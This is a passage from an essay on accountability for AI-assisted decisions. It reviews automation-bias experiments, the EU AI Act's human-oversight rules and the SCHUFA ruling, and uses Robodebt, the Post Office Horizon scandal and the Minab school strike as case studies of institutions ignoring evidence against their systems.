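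Neither Shoemaker's account nor Kiener's supports the revisability thesis, because on both, willingness to revise does not settle whether someone must answer for a decision. Shoemaker requires that a person have some *reason* to revise how she decides, whereas the thesis requires only that she would revise the decision if contrary evidence turned up. A hospital might be willing to change its procedures as soon as it saw good evidence against them, but have used sound procedures and seen no such evidence. Its decisions are revisable, but on an account like Shoemaker's it would have nothing to answer for if a patient were harmed by bad luck. On Kiener's account it may have to answer, because it had a duty to guard against the harm.

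That willingness to revise matters more to how good the answer is. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp distinguish people who wilfully ignore conflicting information from people who did not know about it when they decided. In their view, a recruiter who accepts a wrong score because her employer gives her no time to watch the interview is less to blame than the crew of the Vincennes, who had the flight log in the room.

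## Whether operators can catch the system's errors

It is fair to blame an operator for following a wrong recommendation only if she could have known it was wrong and acted on that knowledge. An operator who misses a mistake that competent people usually catch has probably been careless, which supports the view that operators should be accountable. But if competent people usually miss the system's mistakes too, blaming whoever was on duty makes that person a moral crumple zone, someone held responsible for a failure she had little control over. The institution that relied on her to check, and the supplier that told it to rely on her, are then better candidates for blame.

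*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if she can influence the outcome, has access to the relevant facts, has self-control, and has intentions that fit her role. The first three are also the usual conditions for moral responsibility. So on this account, an ineffective overseer has an excuse only if she lacked one of those three. Otherwise, she failed because she did not really intend to do the job. Researchers can find out which is more common by giving professionals bad advice and observing how they respond.

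### Doctors and planted errors

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half the physicians got sound recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

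*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. Their preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 percent of cases. These averages understate the effect, because the second group's advice was flawed in only three of the six cases. If that group did as well as the first on the other three, its preferred diagnosis was correct in only about 62 percent of the cases with flawed advice.

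The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, suggests that it is. Correct AI advice made the study's 223 health professionals much more accurate, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

Experienced operators catch more of a system's errors but still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced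 radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

Negligence law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague. If very experienced radiologists go wrong more than half the time when the software does, such a misreading is weak evidence that a particular radiologist was careless. However, the experiment doesn't reproduce clinical conditions. The software was wrong in nearly a third of the cases, which gave readers more chance to become suspicious than if it had been wrong in one case in a hundred. But radiologists may take more care with real patients.

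The radiologists had to judge the same image that the software had supposedly judged. Their results do less to excuse operators who could have checked a different kind of evidence, as a detective with a face match or a lawyer with a citation usually can.

### Recruiters and lenders

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested advice that was fairly accurate but discriminatory. They first had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, acting as employers or lenders, chose one person from each of 12 pairs drawn from this group, and earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone. Others used either a "fair" system that ignored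 gender and nationality or a "generic" one that took both into account and strongly favoured men.

The instructions warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also graded each characteristic, so users could see an applicant lose points for being a woman. They still followed the system as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but those who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians.

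This is close to a test of what Baum and colleagues recommend for Herbert, the imagined personnel manager, although a row of plus and minus signs explains little. The system displayed its reasons, and one was plainly bad, but this did not prevent the discrimination.

Yet the professionals often overrode the software. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. But they did not override the discriminatory software more than the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. In their account, people followed advice more when it suited preferences they already had.

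Money may explain some of this, because the generic system predicted performance more accurately (about 92 percent compared with 85) and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever system they had. In interviews, 13 of the participants described their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. If the others thought the same way, they lacked the right intentions rather than the right information, and they have less of an excuse than the physicians in Pakistan. But an employer who rewards performance and gives no guidance on when to override the system does a lot to create those intentions.

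A more accurate system can also make its operators perform worse. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose software was 85 percent accurate did worse than those whose software was 75 percent accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate software spent less time and clicked less, apparently because they trusted it more. A supplier that improves its product may therefore weaken the human check on the errors that remain.

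People seem to resist bad advice better if they form their own view first. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

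Operators who often overrule an accurate system can lose the benefit of using it. Buijsman reports an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from software that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the software, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. Their accuracy was 53.9 percent, slightly below the 55.5 percent accuracy of people who worked without the software.

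### Explanations, training and warnings

Most explanations researchers have tested did not help much. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for physicians who could read a language model's step-by-step reasoning, though its estimates are very imprecise.

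Buijsman doubts that these failures show that understanding a system is useless. A typical explanation lists the features that most influenced an output. People who see such lists are no better at predicting what the system will do next, so they have probably not understood it. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular output easy to check did reduce overreliance. A link from a legal citation to the judgment would presumably do the same, but there is no comparably quick way to check a forecast of how long a patient will need nursing care.

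Training has a mixed record at best. The 20-hour course did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, although there was no untrained group to compare them with. Buijsman also cites a study of 758 management consultants, some of whom used GPT-4 on a business problem for which it lacked important context. Their answers were 23 percent worse than those of consultants who worked without GPT-4. Brief training seems to have widened the gap, which was 29 percent for those who received it and 16 percent for those who did not.

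A warning about the particular case worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

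This is encouraging, but the warning came from other software. The experimenters had planted the errors, so the other three models were not especially likely to make them too. In ordinary use, models trained on similar material might make the same mistake and mark it green, and a physician who had come to rely on the colours would then be less likely to notice it.

### A trial in which workers and software did well together

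The best evidence that oversight can work comes from child protection, where staff must decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. In a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) gave staff real-time support from an algorithm for some of these decisions. Hospital admissions of children for injuries fell by 21 percent, and the agency investigated Black children less. Staff moved investigations towards children at greater risk without mechanically following the algorithm's predictions. Grimon and Mills also estimate that staff and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

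This trial is more persuasive than scores on written cases because it measured what happened to children in an actual agency. But it mainly compares workers with and without the tool, and provides less evidence about how often they caught its mistakes. A tool can improve decisions overall even if its users miss most of its errors.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* likewise notes that child welfare experts have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. In the article's own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after the algorithm was explained to them and they had used it for several rounds. One plausible reason the child welfare experts differed from the radiologists is that they may know things about a family that the algorithm does not, whereas the radiologists and the software were supposedly looking at the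 same image.

### Why catching half the errors may change little

Suppose a benefits office's software recommends stopping 1,000 people's payments, and 40 of the recommendations are wrong. A reviewer catches 20 of the 40, but she also overturns 19 of the 960 correct ones. The 20 errors she missed and the 19 she added make 39, only one fewer than before the review.

She leaves 98 percent of the correct recommendations alone, and slightly more than half of her 39 overrides are right, so she is not careless. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1, so she reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than 24 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. She is about 25 times as likely, so she reduces the total only slightly.

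The same reviewer would be very useful with a bad system and harmful with a better one:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors she catches | Correct ones she overturns | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 20 | 10 | 19 | 29 |

The table assumes that she stays equally alert, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters suggest that people check less when the software is better.

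A count of errors treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be. Overturning a correct recommendation lets someone keep money he was not entitled to, while missing a wrong one takes support from someone who is entitled to it. In the original example, the reviewer cuts wrongful stops from 40 to 20 but allows 19 undeserved payments, and many people would think that worthwhile. The case for accepting such an exchange is stronger still for arrests, provided that police can return to the suspect after further investigation. An institution has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other before it can judge whether its reviewers are doing well, and an operator should not have to make that decision alone.

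### What the AI Act asks of oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a supplier cannot avoid this classification on the grounds that a person makes the final decision.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, the supplier must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any case, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency towards automation bias. The experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI, and the recruiters had been explicitly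 warned about discrimination. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on suppliers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. The value of the second check depends on what the person examines, since two officers who compare the same two photographs of lookalikes will probably make the same mistake.

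The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the institution that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The institution must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a biometric search of recorded material. These rules put the conditions for good oversight largely under the institution's control, which fits the case for institutional accountability. But the article does not say how much time an overseer needs for each case or expressly require the institution to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

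Neither article applies yet. Both were to cover hiring, credit, welfare and police systems from August 2, 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, unchanged hiring system without these duties, but systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare offices, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if unchanged. The regulation also weakened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Institutions now only have to take measures to support their learning.

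### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for consent, contracts and specific legislation, usually with a right to human intervention. An institution might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

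In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low.

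The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a score when it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under this ruling, a supplier can have legal duties even when an employee of another company formally decides, depending on how much the supplier's output influences the decision in practice. European law does not govern the UnitedHealth case, but a court applying this rule would similarly have to examine whether nH Predict only informs the company's physicians, as UnitedHealth claims.

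The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. Override rates would be natural evidence of reliance, but they could mislead in either direction. A lender who follows a very accurate score 99 percent of the time may have checked every case, and one who wants to look independent could override a few scores arbitrarily.

### Green's critique and the conditions for better oversight

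Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool, and the agency and the supplier can then blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

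Green would replace this with what he calls institutional oversight. As *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises it, the institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of the system, and there would be democratic review and approval. An agency that wanted to rely on human overseers would need evidence that those overseers can do the job.

Defenders of oversight can reply that it fails because institutions set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second. Overseers should know that they may override the system, should have trained on cases where it was wrong, and should not suffer in their careers for slowing things down. NaviHealth's coordinators, whose targets were tied to nH Predict, say they worked under nearly the opposite conditions. Defenders usually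 ask for enough time, authority to refuse, monitoring of override rates, and written reasons.

Time does seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. But the errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many get with a real patient. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study could have spent longer on each candidate but chose not to.

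Authority to reject the system's advice is also not sufficient, although it may well be necessary. Participants in these experiments could reject the advice without being punished by a supervisor, and they still did badly. Real operators also have reasons to defer that the experiments leave out, such as fear of a lawsuit. Mock jurors have judged a radiologist more harshly for missing something when the software had flagged it.

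None of these experiments tested whether monitoring override rates improves decisions, and the benefits office example shows how the method could fail. The office's reviewer overturns 39 of every 1,000 recommendations, or 3.9 percent, and the software is wrong 4 percent of the time. A manager comparing the two figures would conclude that the reviewer catches almost every error, but she catches only half. A very low override rate can reveal that nobody is really checking, but a higher rate is weak evidence of good review unless someone also finds out which overrides were right.

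An institution can test whether its reviewers catch the system's errors by mixing in cases whose correct answers it already knows. Airport security does this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. If the benefits office planted 50 wrong recommendations and the reviewer caught 25, it could estimate that her catch rate was between roughly 36 and 64 percent. It would also need to plant correct recommendations, because otherwise she could score perfectly by rejecting everything. It would have to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) proposes giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The participants had complained that without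 such feedback they could not tell whether they or the software had been right.

Written reasons help someone who later has to judge a decision, but they may not improve it. In Pakistan, physicians were scored on the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis, so they had to justify their answers, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores. If an institution demands reasons only from operators who override the system, overriding takes more effort, and the experiment with 2,784 participants suggests that operators will then make fewer corrections. It would be better to have operators record their own view before they see the output. That would also leave evidence of whether they had exercised any judgment, though the hotel review experiment suggests that they might then ignore good advice.

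The reply to Green has some support, chiefly from child protection and the traffic-light trial, but people do not reliably catch errors under the usual conditions. This is a reason to test the people and the software together, as The Parliament Magazine argues the AI Act should require. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) makes a related proposal that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could cover many decisions, but if it tested only the software, it would miss what Dell'Acqua found about recruiters. A benefits office that tested its reviewer together with its software before adopting it would learn that her review lowers the number of errors from 40 to 39, and would have to justify both the software and her post on other grounds.

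## What institutions do when the evidence contradicts the system

An operator who catches an error can usually correct one decision, but any wider change depends on how the institution responds. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's prosecutions of people who ran its branches, and an American missile strike on an Iranian school, someone had noticed the problem years before the institution acted on it.

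Robodebt and the Post Office's Horizon system were ordinary software, without machine learning. The official inquiry into Robodebt described its automation as an extremely rigid set of business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Both cases are still relevant to AI-supported decisions, because whether an institution heeds a tribunal or discloses a known fault has little to do with how its software works. Their faults were relatively easy to explain, whereas a fault in a neural network may be much harder to find and prove. Robodebt is a less direct comparison because it mostly ran without anyone deciding the individual case, which makes it closer to an automated decision than to a supported one.

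### Robodebt

Australians who work while receiving benefits often have to report their income every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a year. The software averaged that total and treated the result as the person's real income in every fortnight. Kyrou (2024), a judge who at the time headed the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, explains the method and what happened to the objections to it in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

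Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming, so she owes nothing. But the software averages her A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. If the rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight and received A$450 too much. Over 13 fortnights that makes A$5,850, and the scheme's 10 percent "recovery fee" raises it to A$6,435.

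Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings. Anyone with irregular work will show a gap between the average and their reports even if they reported honestly, so the gap is very weak evidence of an overpayment. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious files and often asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department told recipients to explain the gap, and raised a debt if they did not reply or if it found their explanation unsatisfactory. It could then deduct money from their benefits, take their tax refunds or send debt collectors. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services from 2022, said the scheme had unlawfully raised debts against 433,000 people, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

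The government had contrary evidence before the scheme began. In December 2014, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a document saying the law might need to change. But the proposal that later went to Cabinet mentioned no legal obstacle and did not disclose the plan to use averaging, according to an account of the inquiry's report in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine.

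Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal also made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaging could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing, but it did not attend. Its written reply to his legal questions skipped two of them and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but continued as before, reasoning that not every tribunal member agreed with him.

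Accepting a loss at the tribunal's first level kept the ruling out of public view, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level but usually published them at the next. In May 2018 the department received advice not to contest another adverse decision, because doing so would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena". The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. Kyrou notes the inquiry's finding that nobody told the department's most senior official about them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a significant ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

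The people who won these cases got new decisions in their own cases, as a right of appeal promises. But 431 decisions amount to about one for every thousand people in the scheme, and the department did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to the rest, leaving the policy unchanged for several years. The Federal Court later said, in a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal, or by appealing so that a court could settle the question. The practice ended through a test case about one woman's debt, which the government conceded in November 2019. The following May, it promised to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people.

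A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of inquiry, reported on the robodebt scheme in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (The Canberra Times, *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*). She found that people had colluded to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. The report's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also criticises the bodies that should have stopped the scheme, including the ombudsman and the tribunal.

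A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, its president must tell ministers about systemic problems, and it can compel a department to attend a hearing. Kyrou believes that such rules would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest. He has an interest in thinking well of the new tribunal, but the duty to publish does mean that a department can no longer keep such decisions from the public by accepting a loss. He concedes that a department could still offer to settle a case to avoid a leading ruling. UnitedHealth's patients accuse that company of roughly the same tactic.

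After the repayments, a first settlement added A$112 million, which people received in 2022. Lawyers later challenged it because it did not account for what the Royal Commission uncovered, including officials' attempts to mislead investigators, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, or A$3,800 each on average. Lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The larger compensation depended on finding out what officials had known, which correcting the debts would not have revealed.

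Named officials have faced few penalties. A public service taskforce found that 12 current and former employees had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the human services department, accounted for 12 of the breaches. She had already left the public service, which cannot penalise former employees.

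The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). The NACC declined to investigate in 2024, then reversed that decision after an inspector criticised its head for staying involved in a matter concerning someone he knew. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, reports that Mark Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading colleagues in another department as they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson did so by misleading the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not admit key statements from its investigation.

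The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corruption. In Morrison (2026), *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, the former prime minister treats this finding as clearing him of misleading Cabinet. But the commission was looking for corrupt conduct in specific events, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

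### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Most British post offices are run by subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. From 1999 the Post Office, which the government owns, gave them accounting software called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. If the software recorded more cash than the branch had, the Post Office demanded the difference and often accused the subpostmaster of theft or false accounting. It brought many cases itself, since English law allows private prosecutions. Over 15 years it prosecuted 736 people on evidence from Horizon, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office inquiry must examine rule on IT evidence*.

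A change in the law made it easier for prosecutors to rely on computer records. A 1984 statute had required them to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it does not. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

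The barrister Paul Marshall, in *Naivety of computer evidence leaves door ajar for more miscarriages of justice*, argues that the legal presumption of computer reliability depends on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that they cause most of them. The presumption can mislead a court even if a system is very rarely wrong. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 balances. The software is right 99.99 percent of the time, but it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If 30 subpostmasters a year steal enough to leave a similar gap, an unexplained shortfall is about twice as likely to come from the bug as from theft. The court sees only the accounts in which something has gone wrong, so the system's general reliability is weak evidence that it was right about them.

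At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the prosecution taunted her for being unable to identify any fault in her Horizon terminal. She could show only that her accounts did not balance. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. To rebut the legal presumption that the computer was working properly, she needed information about bugs that Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

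Shortly before Misra's trial, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug that gave dozens of branches false balances. They noted that it could affect legal cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data, but nobody told Misra. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had testified against her, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but the people convicted with the help of his evidence did not see the warning until 2020. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that he had not understood an expert witness's duties. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

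Subpostmasters began to compare their experiences after Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009. Many had believed they were the only ones with such losses. They took the Post Office to the High Court, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money opposing them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 the court ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Courts quashed the first six convictions a year later and another 39 in April 2021. But hundreds of people had still not been cleared in January 2024, when a television drama caused public outrage. Within five months, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once, accepting that the law might clear some guilty people.

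The law overturned subpostmasters' convictions without requiring anyone to appeal, a correction that Robodebt's victims did not get from the tribunal. But it did not cover the roughly 100 subpostmasters whom the welfare department had prosecuted for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Reviews of those cases were behind schedule in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Overturning the convictions also did not fix the branch accounts. In a 2024 survey of 1,000 serving subpostmasters, reported in Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, 57 percent said they had experienced unexplained shortfalls.

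The government refused in 2022 to review the presumption. A minister said that it applied widely and was "rebuttable if there is evidence to the contrary". That describes the law fairly but leaves out what happened to Misra. The government asked for views on reform in 2025, and the presumption was still in force that October.

Restoring the 1984 rule would probably not be enough for AI. A face-matching program that picks out an innocent lookalike is working properly in the ordinary sense, because it was built to find similar faces. A prosecutor could prove that the program had not malfunctioned without showing that the match deserved any weight. A better rule would require evidence of how often such a program is wrong in similar searches.

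The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chair, Wyn Williams, found that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people killed themselves because of what happened to them. The volume dealt mainly with the harm people suffered and their compensation, and deferred a detailed account of who was responsible.

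The consequences for individuals have so far been slight in comparison. Paula Vennells, a former Post Office chief executive, lost a royal honour in 2024. Jane MacLeod, its former head lawyer, faces a disciplinary tribunal, but the allegation is that she failed to cooperate with the inquiry by not testifying in person. A police investigation was continuing in June 2026. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the compensation process for victims as slow and adversarial. The 555 people who won in the High Court settled for £57.75 million, but kept only about £12 million after paying legal costs and the investors who had funded the case.

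### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its account of what went wrong inside the military comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. When the article appeared in late September, the Pentagon had not published its report, which the officials said had been almost complete for several months.

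The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Military Times. But the main American intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility. Bloomberg's sources say that an analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The note could therefore have existed for almost seven years without reaching anyone choosing targets.

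The military entered the site into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan strikes. Staff used Maven to prepare target lists in minutes instead of hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. If the record of a site is wrong, a high ranking and a well-written justification can make the target look better supported without adding any evidence about what is there.

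According to Bloomberg's sources, some personnel at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This resembles automation bias, except that they seem to have relied on the absence of a warning rather than on a recommendation. The absence of a warning is evidence that a record is sound only if the software would have flagged a bad one.

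Palantir denies that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and it says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. Some Palantir employees work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, so even if the company is right about its contract, it is fair to ask whether they knew what users expected of the software. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found anomalies. This suggests that the check was feasible earlier, but it doesn't show that Palantir had a duty to provide it then.

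People did review the target. According to The New Indian Express's summary of the officials' account, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally take part in the process, and confidence in the site's classification remained high throughout. Several reviews give much less protection if they all depend on one record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30 percent chance of catching a mistake. If they use separate sources, the chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. If they all check the same database entry, that chance may be close to 70 percent.

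A team that assesses the risk to civilians might have supplied a separate source. The Pentagon had expanded such teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, but a later defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was free to reverse that change and cut most of them. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the site, though Bloomberg's sources could not tell whether a review would have prompted a warning.

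The public explanation has been poor. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American, the officials said, but President Trump at one point suggested Iran was to blame. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

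Hindustan Times reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In the mission's view, the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and the failure "went beyond negligence". On this reasoning, attackers have to check the target themselves, and expecting software to do it is no defence. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

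Karen Gibson, a retired general who was once Central Command's director of intelligence, said in March that a commander would ultimately be held responsible for a lethal strike, "not a machine or a software engineer". As of late September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

### How 43 disputes over AI ended

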